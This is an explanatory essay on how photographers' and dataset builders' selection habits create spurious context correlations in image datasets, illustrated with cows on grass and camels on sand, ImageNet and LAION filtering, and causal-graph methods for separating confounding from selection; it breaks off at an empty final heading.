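# Photographers' selection habits as confounding in image datasets: how models absorb them and which causal methods remove them

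## Objects, contexts, confounding and selection

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what is in it, such as "cow" or "camel". Engineers build one by training a model on a labelled image dataset, a collection of pictures that each come with the name of an object they show. Everything else about a picture, such as the ground, the sky, a second animal, the light or the camera angle, is a context feature. Some context features appear more often with one object than with another. Most photographs of cows also show grass, for example, and a model trained on them may depend on the grass to identify cows.

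The standard example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the top five labels that Clarifai, a commercial tagging service, gave to each of three pictures of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the labels included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", all with a confidence of 0.99. For a beach scene, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures are only anecdotal evidence, and the paper uses them only to introduce a larger study with automatic wildlife cameras. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned the example into a thought experiment, though retellings can make it sound like a laboratory result. Someone collects pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and of camels, mostly in deserts. A neural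 network trained on these pictures fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has kept its error low by telling green landscapes from beige ones.

Current models still have this weakness. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of vision models on photographs that pair an object with something it usually appears with (a cow with a bird) or something it doesn't (a cow with a clock). Scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower for the unusual pairings, depending on the model. In an office scene from *ORIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the mouse but missed a train.

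### How to read a causal graph

Explaining why cows and grass appear together in pictures requires some terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with causes. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) defines a cause as something that changes an outcome when somebody perturbs it. In a causal graph, each point is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

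Their example is a study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Shelves do nothing for gums. Income and education lead people to own more books and also to look after their teeth, so the graph has one variable with arrows to two others:

bookshelves ← social position → gum disease

This shape is a fork, and the variable in the middle is a confounder. In a chain, the arrows all point in the same direction, as when social position affects what people know about brushing and that knowledge affects their gums. The two ends are associated in both a fork and a chain. If no other path connects them, the association disappears when we compare only people with the same value of the middle variable, which statisticians call conditioning on that variable.

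A collider is a variable influenced by two others, and conditioning on it can create an association between them. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, illustrate this with two independent coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin lands heads. If the bell rings, two tails is ruled out, which leaves three equally likely outcomes. If the first coin shows tails, the other must show heads; if the first shows heads, the other is heads only half the time. The coins are therefore associated when the bell rings, although neither influences the other. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes the classic medical example, the hospital sample. Risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can be negatively associated among patients, since either one may have put a person in hospital.

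### Two ways to get the same pictures

Confounding and selection both occur in image collections. Let Y be the labelled object and Z a context feature. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes how each can link Y and Z when neither causes the other. Under confounding, an unobserved common cause U influences both, forming a fork. Under selection, a data point enters the sample only if a condition S holds, and S depends on both Y and Z. S is then a collider, and anyone who uses the sample conditions on it, even unintentionally. The paper's example of selection is a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, the dataset will link genre and score even if the two are unrelated among all films.

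Climate is a plausible confounder of the association between cows and grass. Rain makes grass grow and cattle worth keeping, while drought leaves sand and favours camels. Selection occurs when people choose which animals to photograph and which pictures to post. To illustrate both effects, suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 camels, and people photograph and post an animal with probability 0.9 if it is in its typical surroundings and 0.1 if it is in the other surroundings.

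| Group | Animals in the world | Probability of a posted picture | Images in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 800 | 0.9 | 720 |
| Cow on sand | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Camel on grass | 200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Camel on sand | 800 | 0.9 | 720 |

In the world, 80% of cows stand on grass. In the dataset, 720 out of 740 do, or 97.3%. The change looks larger in odds. Selection multiplies the odds of grass to sand by 0.9/0.1 = 9, from 4 to 1 in the world to 36 to 1 in the dataset.

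Suppose climate causes all of the imbalance in the world. Then an observer who comes across a cow has an 80% chance of seeing grass under it, or P(grass | cow) = 0.8. If someone instead leads a cow to one of the 2,000 spots at random, the chance of grass is 50%, since the cow does not alter the ground. This is written P(grass | do(cow)) = 0.5, where "do" marks a value set by intervention. Climate, the confounder, causes the difference between the two probabilities.

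Either mechanism alone could have produced the dataset. Suppose first that a photographer posts one picture of every animal, so there is no selection. A wet region, all grass, holds 720 cows and 20 camels, and a dry region, all sand, holds 20 cows and 720 camels. Suppose instead that climate plays no part, and that 2,000 cows and 2,000 camels are each split evenly between grass and sand. People post typical pairings (cows on grass, camels on sand) with probability 0.72 and atypical ones with probability 0.02, which gives the same image counts. Nobody could use the counts to tell which case produced them, but the two cases need different remedies. Photographing animals at random would remove an imbalance caused by selection but not one caused by climate.

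Researchers use this distinction loosely. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the green pastures to "selection bias", although real cows spend much of their time on grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates "world-induced" correlations from "sampling-induced" ones. The correlation between waterbirds and water is world-induced because waterbirds are on water more often than landbirds are, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is sampling-induced. In the invented example, the 80% is world-induced and the rise to 97.3% is sampling-induced. The world-induced category is wider than confounding, though, because it includes cases where the object causes its context, as when a farmer buys cows and then sows pasture for them.

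However the animal and the ground came to be paired, both affect the image's pixels, and a classifier predicts the animal from those pixels. Veitch and colleagues call this predicting in the anti-causal direction, from an effect to its cause.

### Groups and averages

Each row of the table is a group, meaning one combination of label and context. A rule that ignores the animal and labels every grass image "cow" and every sand image "camel" gets 1,440 of the 1,480 images right, an accuracy of 97.3%. Its accuracy over all the animals in the world would be 80%. It gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it handles worst, is zero.

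Ordinary training takes no account of groups. Its name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, and it chooses the model f that makes the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an image, y is its label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The 40 atypical images supply 2.7% of the terms in this average, so a model can do badly on all of them and still score fairly well overall.

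Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave the worst-group measure its usual form, which is the largest of the groups' average losses. They also built a dataset, Waterbirds, by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images (the match with the cow figures is a coincidence) and 60.0% in its worst group. The crude rule scored zero in its worst group, so the network had learned something about birds, but it still relied on the background enough to misclassify two in five images in that group.

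### What makes a correlation "spurious"

Most researchers would call the link between cows and grass a spurious correlation. In statistics, the established meaning of "spurious" is that the correlation is not causal and arises by chance or through a third variable, but machine learning papers seldom use the word that way. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) read 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in 12 (4%).

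They found four practical complaints instead, and papers often made more than one. The most common, in 44% of papers, was that a correlation fails to generalize to new data. In 36%, the objection was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, as when an author assumes that only the animal's pixels should count. In 28%, the concern was harm. For instance, online abuse does mention minority groups disproportionately often, but a filter that relies on this correlation will penalize innocent mentions of them. In 18%, the complaint was that a person doing the same task would not use the feature.

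These tests can give different answers for the same patch of grass. Bell and Wang also point out that researchers who appeal to generalization rarely specify which new data they mean, and no rule generalizes to all conceivable data. Formal definitions conflict too. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that a spurious attribute not predict the label, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a correlation can be both perfect and spurious. The second view seems right for photographs, where grass is a problem because it predicts cows so well in the training set.

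A non-causal correlation can still be useful. In an example from Bell and Wang, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other fairly well. Bashir and colleagues note that yellow fingertips may help predict gum disease without causing it. Whether a model should use such a cue depends on the model's purpose. If the task were to identify the habitat in a picture rather than the bird, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the shortcut.

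Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against treating all background as contamination. In two of their example photographs, the surroundings help identify a dog that is almost unrecognisable without its owners and a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, a large labelled dataset, in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier had got wrong. Background can also mislead, as in their example of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard. In their own tests, cropping out the background improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures and reduced it on familiar ones. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) reports the same effects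 in models that describe images in words. The scene helps them identify an object that belongs in it but distracts them from one that does not.

So context is evidence, but its usefulness depends on how closely the pictures a model is used on resemble its training pictures. In the cow and camel example, suppose a blurred animal stands on grass and its outline alone favours camel over cow by 10 to 1. In the world, cows on grass outnumber camels on grass 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 10 to 4 in favour of camel, a probability of 71%. In the dataset the ratio is 36 to 1, and a classifier that has learned it will give odds of 36 to 10 in favour of cow, a probability of 78%. "Cow" is the better answer for sorting more pictures that people have chosen to post, but the wrong one for a fixed camera that records whatever walks past.

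## How a photograph gets into a training set

In the invented cow example, one decision (whether to photograph and post an animal) multiplied the odds of grass under a cow by nine. Real photographs go through several such decisions before anyone trains a model on them, and the effects multiply. Six steps that each favour grass by only 1.5 to 1 together multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11.

People's preference for a background strengthens its association with an object only when the preference depends on the object. If people post any animal on grass 1.5 times as readily as the same animal on sand, the odds of grass rise by a factor of 1.5 for both cows and camels, and the ratio between the two odds does not change.

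| Step | Who or what decides | What the decision can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the picture | Photographer | Object, surroundings, viewpoint, light |
| Posting it | Photographer | The picture, its audience, access to the website |
| Describing it | Photographer or web editor | What seems worth saying, and in which language |
| Finding it | Search engine | The text, the query, possibly the picture |
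| Checking it | Paid annotators | The picture and the proposed label |
| Filtering it | A model that compares images with text | The picture and its text |

Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced the usual names for these problems in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. Selection bias means that a dataset contains too many pictures of certain kinds, such as street scenes or the results of keyword searches. Capture bias comes from photographers taking pictures of an object in similar ways. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues include both the camera and the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting in this category. Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing.

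Negative-set bias concerns the pictures without the object. Torralba and Efros give the example of a training set in which every boat is on water. To learn to recognize boats rather than water, a classifier would also need many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats. To measure the problem, they trained car and person detectors on six datasets, then replaced each test set's negative examples with a mixture from all six. Performance fell by 15 to 22% on three of the datasets, which suggests that the detectors had never learned to reject things common in the other datasets.

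### Taking and posting the picture

The best-known capture bias is that the object is almost always in the middle. Torralba and Efros found another when they searched Google Images for "mug" and saw that nearly all the handles pointed right. When they compared the most distinctive cars in several datasets, they saw side views in Caltech-101 and racing cars in ImageNet. These are impressions rather than counts, and the search engine may have influenced the direction of the mug handles as much as photographers did.

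*A survey on bias in visual datasets* (Fabbrizzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Heuer and colleagues of the pictures that major US news websites ran with articles about obesity between 2002 and 2009. The pictures left out the heads of 59% of the obese people and 6% of the others. They showed only the abdomen of 52% of the obese people and of none of the others. The framing depended on whether the person was obese, regardless of whether photographers or picture editors were responsible. A model trained on these pictures to recognise obesity could therefore do fairly well by checking for a missing head.

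A dataset collected from a website also reflects the habits of the people who post there. Thomee, Shamma and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, released a list of 99.2 million photographs uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr between 2004 and 2014 under licences that permit reuse. Salvaggio (2024), in *The Ghost Stays in the Picture, Part 2*, counts 578,268 contributors, an average of about 170 photographs each, but a single street photographer supplied 200,000. London, Paris, Tokyo, New York, San Francisco and Hong Kong each have more than 10,000 photographs. Thomee and colleagues checked that the collection was representative of Flickr, not of the world.

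An automatic tagger assigned "outdoor" to around 44 million items in the collection and "people" to only 11 million, according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). People may mostly photograph landscapes, or they may be more willing to show landscapes to strangers. Researchers would need the pictures people never shared to tell which, and they don't have them.

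In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) looked up where the Flickr photographs in the standard datasets ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages came from. Relative to world population, the datasets had far too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Location affects both how an object looks and what surrounds it, so this geographic skew also skews the contexts in which objects appear.

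DeVries and colleagues tested five commercial recognition services and one research model, as of February 2019, on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 15 to 20 percentage points higher on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. It was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. Several services labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food. Toothbrushes were harder to recognise in homes without a bathroom. DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap partly to unfamiliar contexts and partly to objects that look different, but they judged this from individual pictures and did not measure how much each contributes.

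### Captions and search engines

Anyone collecting pictures of cows from the web has to find them by their text, so which pictures they collect depends on what people wrote. People seldom write down what a picture makes obvious, a habit called reporting bias. The owner of a cow in a meadow may post its picture as "Daisy, last May", whereas a tourist who sees a cow on a beach has reason to mention both the cow and the beach. Reporting bias can therefore counteract photographers' preference for typical scenes. It also makes captions an unreliable guide to how often things appear in the pictures.

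Much of the text that accompanies images on the web does not describe them. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of images had no alt text, the description that screen readers read aloud to blind users. Among images that had alt text, 10.9% had filler such as the word "blank". Website owners also write alt text to attract search engines. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) notes that some pictures on Flickr have many tags and a long description, while others lack even a title.

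Dataset builders usually start from a list of English nouns and search for each one. DeVries and colleagues ran the same Flickr searches in English and Hindi and got visibly different pictures. An English search for weddings returns mainly American ones, which look little like Indian weddings. Search ranking may also skew the selection. Fabbrizzi and colleagues describe a study by Kay and colleagues, which found that Google image results for construction workers were more likely to show women in an unprofessional or sexualised way. It is unclear whether the ranking algorithm caused this or merely reflected popular pages that already showed women this way.

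Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) point out in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that this procedure is what survey statisticians call quota sampling. The builder decides how many pictures each class needs and fills each quota with whatever pictures are convenient. Quotas can guarantee as many camels as cows, but they don't limit how many of the cows stand on grass. Estimates from a quota sample are reliable only if the selection within each quota is close to random, and taking the top results of a search is not.

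### What annotators keep

For ImageNet, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, selected the candidate pictures that showed the intended class. ImageNet's builders kept only pictures with a high selection frequency, which is the share of workers who accept a picture for a class. This decision depends directly on the image, so a goldfish half hidden by weeds may be rejected while one in a bowl passes easily.

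Selection frequency became important when Recht and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process to make a new test set, ImageNetV2, and found that existing classifiers did noticeably worse on it. They had tried to make the new pictures as clear as the originals by matching selection frequencies. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, 40% of the new ones would too.

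Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching, because a picture's selection frequency can only be estimated from a limited number of workers. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of ten workers approves a clear picture with probability 0.9 and a doubtful one with probability 0.6. A clear picture then gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time, and a doubtful one 12.1%.

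In a collection that earlier filtering has left 90% clear, a picture with eight votes has a 0.94 probability of being clear, and the average true frequency of such pictures is 0.88. In a fresh pool of search results that is only 30% clear, the probability is 0.41 and the average is 0.72. All these pictures score 0.8, but those from the fresh pool are more doubtful on average. A replication that matches the scores will therefore contain harder pictures, and accuracy will drop even if the models have no other weakness.

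Makino, Geras and Cho (2022) also argue, in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*, that matching on selection frequency means conditioning on a collider, because selection frequency depends on both the picture and its label. They suggest, but do not test, that the resulting association may explain the drop. Using more workers per picture would fix the measurement error, but matching would still condition on a collider.

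### What automatic filters keep

Human annotators cannot check billions of pictures, so builders of web-scale datasets use a model instead, usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. CLIP turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, u and v, called embeddings. The filter computes the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

and discards the pair if the result falls below a threshold. Hong and colleagues list the thresholds. It was 0.3 for LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs. For DataComp, another open collection, the filter kept the best-scoring 30% of 12.8 billion pairs. LAION-5B, with 5 billion pairs, began as 50 billion.

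A CLIP filter's decision to keep or remove an image-text pair depends on the image, the text and what CLIP learned from its own training data, which included about 15 million pairs from YFCC100M. Hong and colleagues audited the DataComp filter and found that it removed pairs relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than others. It was more likely to keep data related to Western countries, and it kept pairs from stock-photo sites and US and British news sites at well above the average rate. Some of the groups it removed most often were already scarce in the unfiltered data, so filtering reduced their share further. The audit inferred these groups from words and images, which introduces errors.

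The audit covered people, places and websites, not objects and backgrounds. A picture of a cow on a beach could well score lower for the caption "cow" than one of a cow in a meadow, because CLIP learned the word from typical pictures, but the audit did not test this. DataComp shows a trace of a similar effect. Its builders also kept pictures that resemble ImageNet's, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) suggests that this is why its pictures contain fewer different objects than those in the two other collections the paper examined. If so, the pictures that annotators accepted for ImageNet around 2009 still influence which pictures enter datasets that no annotator has checked.

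### ImageNet rebuilt from captions

A version of ImageNet built without anyone looking at the pictures can help show how much it matters that the decision-maker sees them. Shirali and Hardt (2024) built one in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*. Each ImageNet class corresponds to a set of synonyms with a short definition. From LAION-400M, they took the 21 million image-text pairs whose text contained one of the synonyms, then kept those whose text was close enough in meaning to the class name and definition. This step removed sportswear from the class "cougar", for example, because "puma" is one of its synonyms. They also dropped pictures that matched several classes or had the class name written in them. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

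Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own test pictures. The LAIONet pictures do not seem inherently harder, because CLIP, which classified both sets without any training on the task, did almost equally well on them (a difference of 2%). However, a CLIP filter chose the LAIONet pictures, which may give CLIP an advantage on them, as Shirali and Hardt acknowledge. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet pictures resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet pictures did, and the models did worst in the classes where this difference was largest.

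Shirali and Hardt explain this with two causal graphs. In both, the class gives rise to a picture and a text:

- LAIONet: picture ← class → text → selection
- ImageNet: the same arrows, plus picture → selection

In the LAIONet graph, the text is an information bottleneck. Once the text T is known, selection S carries no further information about the picture X:

P(X | T, S = 1) = P(X | T)

If a photo of a cow on sand and a photo of a cow on grass are both captioned "my cow", a rule that uses only captions must treat them the same, but an annotator who sees the pictures can prefer the one on grass. Searching for a text such as "cow in a green meadow" would let the background partly influence which images are selected, so Shirali and Hardt searched for class names and definitions and avoided visual descriptions.

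The explanation requires that the picture itself influenced whether it was selected for ImageNet. "What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION" tested for this in three ways. The first test used the three versions of ImageNetV2, whose average selection frequencies are 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. If annotators' preferences reduce variety, stricter agreement should reduce it further, and it did. The 0.73 version was about as varied as LAIONet, and the versions moved closer to ImageNet as the frequency rose.

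Another test used ImageNet-Captions, in which Fang and colleagues had recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet. Most of the texts fitted their class well, but for a sizeable minority, on average at least 5% of the other classes fitted better. A search of the text alone would probably not have put those pictures in their class. The last test matched each recovered text with the LAION picture whose text was most similar. The LAION pictures were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes, which would not be expected if only the text mattered.

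The comparison of ImageNetV2 versions is the most convincing of these, since strictness is the main thing that changes. The recovered texts may be incomplete, and many had no close match in LAION. LAION also draws on the whole web and ImageNet largely on Flickr, so a difference in source could account for some of the extra variety. The LAIONet graph is an idealisation too. Every pair in LAION-400M had already passed a CLIP filter that looked at the picture, so an arrow from picture to selection exists there as well. And a caption bottleneck acts only on pictures that somebody has already taken and posted. It can stop the dataset builder from adding a preference for cows on grass, but it cannot remove the photographer's. (Other ways of collecting pictures vary the context on purpose.)

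### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

If datasets were fair samples of the same visual world, a classifier could do no better than chance at identifying which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets, and it identified the right one 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. When the pictures were cropped to show only cars, a classifier choosing among five datasets was still right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The differences between datasets also made models worse at recognizing cars in pictures from other datasets. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with cars above pictures without, was 53.4% when training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they did not.

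Later datasets were much larger and supposedly more diverse, yet *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) found that it had become easier to tell which dataset a picture came from. Liu and He trained a neural network on a million pictures each from YFCC100M, DataComp and CC, a set of 12 million captioned web images. It identified the source of new pictures 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC100M and treated them as separate datasets. The network could memorise small samples but did no better than chance on new pictures, so its success with the original datasets reflects real differences between them.

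Zeng and colleagues tried to identify those differences by removing different kinds of information from the pictures and training a new model on each version. Their training runs were shorter, so their baseline is slightly lower.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Object outlines (two methods) | 71.0% and 73.2% |
| Depth, meaning how far away each point is | 73.1% |
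| A map of object types without their appearance | 69.8% |
| A machine-written caption (short and long) | 63.8% and 66.1% |
| The picture's average colour | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

A one-sentence description was enough to identify which dataset an image came from nearly two-thirds of the time. Traffic lights, telephone poles and other outdoor structures were distinctive of YFCC100M, whose pictures were also darker. Household items and products were distinctive of CC and DataComp.

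Saleknia and Sabokrou argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) that these experiments exaggerate the differences in content. The three datasets contain pictures of different sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When networks trained on the guessing task were given meaningless computer-generated textures 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, they assigned 75 to 83% of them to DataComp. Resizing every picture in two stages, which blurs the traces, lowered accuracy on real pictures from around 85% to around 70%. Saleknia and Sabokrou then used an algorithm to sort the pictures into three groups by content, without telling it which dataset each came from. The groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

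The resizing traces are clearly real, but 47% underestimates how much the contents differ. An algorithm that sorts pictures without labels finds the most prominent divisions, perhaps people against landscapes, and these may not match the divisions between datasets. Captions carry hardly any trace of resizing, yet they still identified the source 64 to 66% of the time. Liu and He's network was still 68.4% accurate after they shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels. Content alone therefore seems enough to identify the source about two times in three.

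Saleknia and Sabokrou also find that the datasets differ in subject matter: CC has people, clothing and interiors, DataComp has product shots, and YFCC100M has outdoor scenes. Zeng and colleagues trace the outdoor scenes to what Flickr's members like to post, and the isolated objects on plain backgrounds to DataComp's filters. A bicycle is likely to be leaning against a wall in YFCC100M but shown on a white background in DataComp, so the training images in either dataset would mostly have one kind of background.

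## Telling confounding from selection with causal graphs

The white background behind DataComp's bicycles comes from people's choices, but cows appear on grass partly because they often stand on it in real life. To work out how much people's choices and the real world each contribute to a pairing, researchers draw the possible explanations as causal graphs and compare what the graphs imply.

### Three graphs

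In the cow and camel example, the animal and the ground both shape the image. They can become associated in three ways:

- Common cause: animal ← climate → ground
- Selection on the animal and the ground: animal → selection ← ground
- Selection on the image: animal → image ← ground, and image → selection

The d-separation rule extends the rules for single chains, forks and colliders to whole graphs. A path is blocked if any chain, fork or collider along it stops the association, and two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked. Conditioning on an effect of a collider opens a path just as conditioning on the collider does. In the third graph the image is a collider and selection is its effect, so using the dataset links the animal to the ground there too.

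The common cause need not be visible in the picture. Makino and colleagues give the example of a model that has to recognise hats and scarves in indoor photographs. The season affects which clothes people wear together, although no picture shows the weather. A model that learns to infer a hat from a scarf may then fail on pictures from another season.

The same image collection can often be drawn with either graph. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) uses the second graph for an example with cows and camels. One database shows cows on French farms and camels in Middle Eastern deserts. Another shows both animals in Africa, where the grass is brown in the dry season, so the link between animal and ground colour is weaker. Chaibub Neto treats the choice of regions as selection, but the first graph fits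 at least as well, because the region influences both which animals live there and what they stand on.

Selection on the image, unlike selection on the animal and the ground, can change the mix of pictures within each group. If people decide only by animal and ground, the posted pictures of cows on sand are a small but fair sample of all such pictures. But suppose half the pictures of cows on sand are close-ups, and annotators who look at the image accept 90% of the close-ups but 30% of the distant shots. Close-ups then make up 75% of the accepted pictures. Giving cows on sand more weight in training would correct the size of the group but not the mix of pictures in it.

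### Splitting the odds ratio

The odds ratio measures how strongly the animal and the ground go together. It is the odds of grass under a cow divided by the odds of grass under a camel. Among the animals in the world it is (800/200) / (200/800) = 16, and in the dataset it is (720/20) / (20/720) = 1,296. Each count in the dataset is a count in the world multiplied by a probability of posting, so the posting probabilities form an odds ratio of their own, (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81, and

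1,296 = 16 × 81.

Anyone who has only the dataset knows the product but neither factor. If the groups are symmetrical, as in the example, all of these splits give the same 1,480 pictures:

| Cows on grass in the world | World's odds ratio | Preference for posting typical pairings | Selection odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.3% | 1,296 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 92.3% | 144 | 3 to 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 16 | 9 to 1 | 81 |
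| 50% | 1 | 36 to 1 | 1,296 |

Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for selection, dividing the observed odds ratio by an estimate of the selection odds ratio. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths between users of two kinds of inhaler who were in hospital with COVID-19. The observed odds ratio was 1.07, but some severely ill patients had never reached hospital. Death records showed how many of them died, but not how many recovered at home. Under four assumptions about the missing patients, the corrected odds ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.28. For photographs, the equivalent of the death records would be a count of the pictures people took but never posted.

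Interventions could separate the two factors. If someone led every animal to a random spot, the odds ratio in the world would be 1, but the odds ratio in the dataset would be 81 because people would still post selectively. This is why Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, stress that randomized experiments cannot remove selection bias. If someone instead left the animals where they stood and posted a picture of every one, the odds ratio in the dataset would be 16.

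Some kinds of selection do not change the odds ratio. If a dataset builder keeps all 1,000 cows and a random tenth of the camels, the counts are 800, 200, 20 and 80, and the odds ratio is still 16. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) derives the exact condition under which selected data still give the right odds ratio. The quotas builders set for each class would meet this condition if builders filled each one at random.

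### Counterfactual invariance

Suppose the same cow, in the same pose and light, had stood on sand instead of grass. A classifier that ignores context would give the same answer. Veitch and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let X(z) be the image that would have resulted if someone had set the context to z and left everything else alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the context if

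f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of contexts z and z′, apart from cases with probability zero.

Their analysis divides an image into three parts. In a picture of a cow, the context does not influence the animal's outline, the bare ground has no causal connection to the animal, and hoofprints in mud depend on both. They call the association between label Y and context Z purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X₁, Z,

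where ⊥ means "is independent of" and X₁ is the part that the context does not influence. In other words, once we know the outline and the kind of ground, the rest of the image adds nothing about which animal it is. Hoofprints break this condition, because a cow's differ from a camel's. A counterfactually invariant classifier has to ignore them all the same, since they would vanish if the cow stood on rock. Invariance can therefore cost accuracy, even in places where the extra clue is reliable.

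Nobody can check invariance directly, because there is no picture of the same cow on sand. Veitch and colleagues therefore prove which patterns an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. They call these patterns signatures.

| Direction | Source of the association | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes image (anticausal) | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
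| Image causes label | Confounding, no selection | f(X) is independent of Z |
| Image causes label | Selection, no confounding, purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

The proof uses d-separation. An invariant predictor depends only on X₁, the outline, so the signature follows from the paths between the outline and the context. In the anticausal case, the paths are

- outline ← animal ← climate → ground
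- outline ← animal → selection ← ground

Both paths run through the animal, which is not a collider on either, so conditioning on the label blocks them. For this kind of classifier, there is no need to know whether confounding or selection produced the association.

If the image causes the label, the distinction does matter. Veitch and colleagues' example is the number of "helpful" votes for a product review, which readers give after reading the text. The context feature is the review's tone. Under confounding, the path is

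text → votes ← product type → tone

Here the votes are a collider, so the path is blocked until someone conditions on them. Under selection, the path is

text → votes → selection ← tone

Using the dataset opens this path, and conditioning on the votes closes it. Requiring the association to be purely spurious rules out another path, in which the tone changes something in the text that affects the votes. Conditioning on the votes would open that path.

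The signatures are generally incompatible, and choosing the wrong one can greatly reduce accuracy. In the cow dataset, 97.3% of the grass pictures and 2.7% of the sand pictures show cows. A perfect classifier satisfies independence given the label, because it labels every cow correctly on either ground. It badly fails unconditional independence, because it predicts "cow" far more often on grass. A classifier required to predict "cow" equally often on both grounds could get at most 780 of the 1,480 pictures right, or 52.7%.

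A dataset may also contain several context features, some correlated with the label through confounding and others through selection. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) extends the result to this case. No single rule is right for both kinds, because the features a model uses should be unconditionally independent of a confounded context feature but independent of a selected one given the label.

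This assumes that selection depends only on the label and the context. If selection also depends on the image itself, an invariant classifier can fail the test. Suppose half of all cow pictures are close-ups, and annotators accept every close-up, 80% of the distant cows on grass and 20% of those on sand. Close-ups then make up 56% of the accepted cow pictures on grass and 83% on sand. A classifier that uses only the cow's outline and recognises every close-up but only half the distant cows is right on 78% of the accepted cow pictures on grass and 92% on sand. Its predictions are therefore correlated with the ground even among cows, although moving a cow from grass to sand would never change its prediction.

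### Why the signatures are not sufficient

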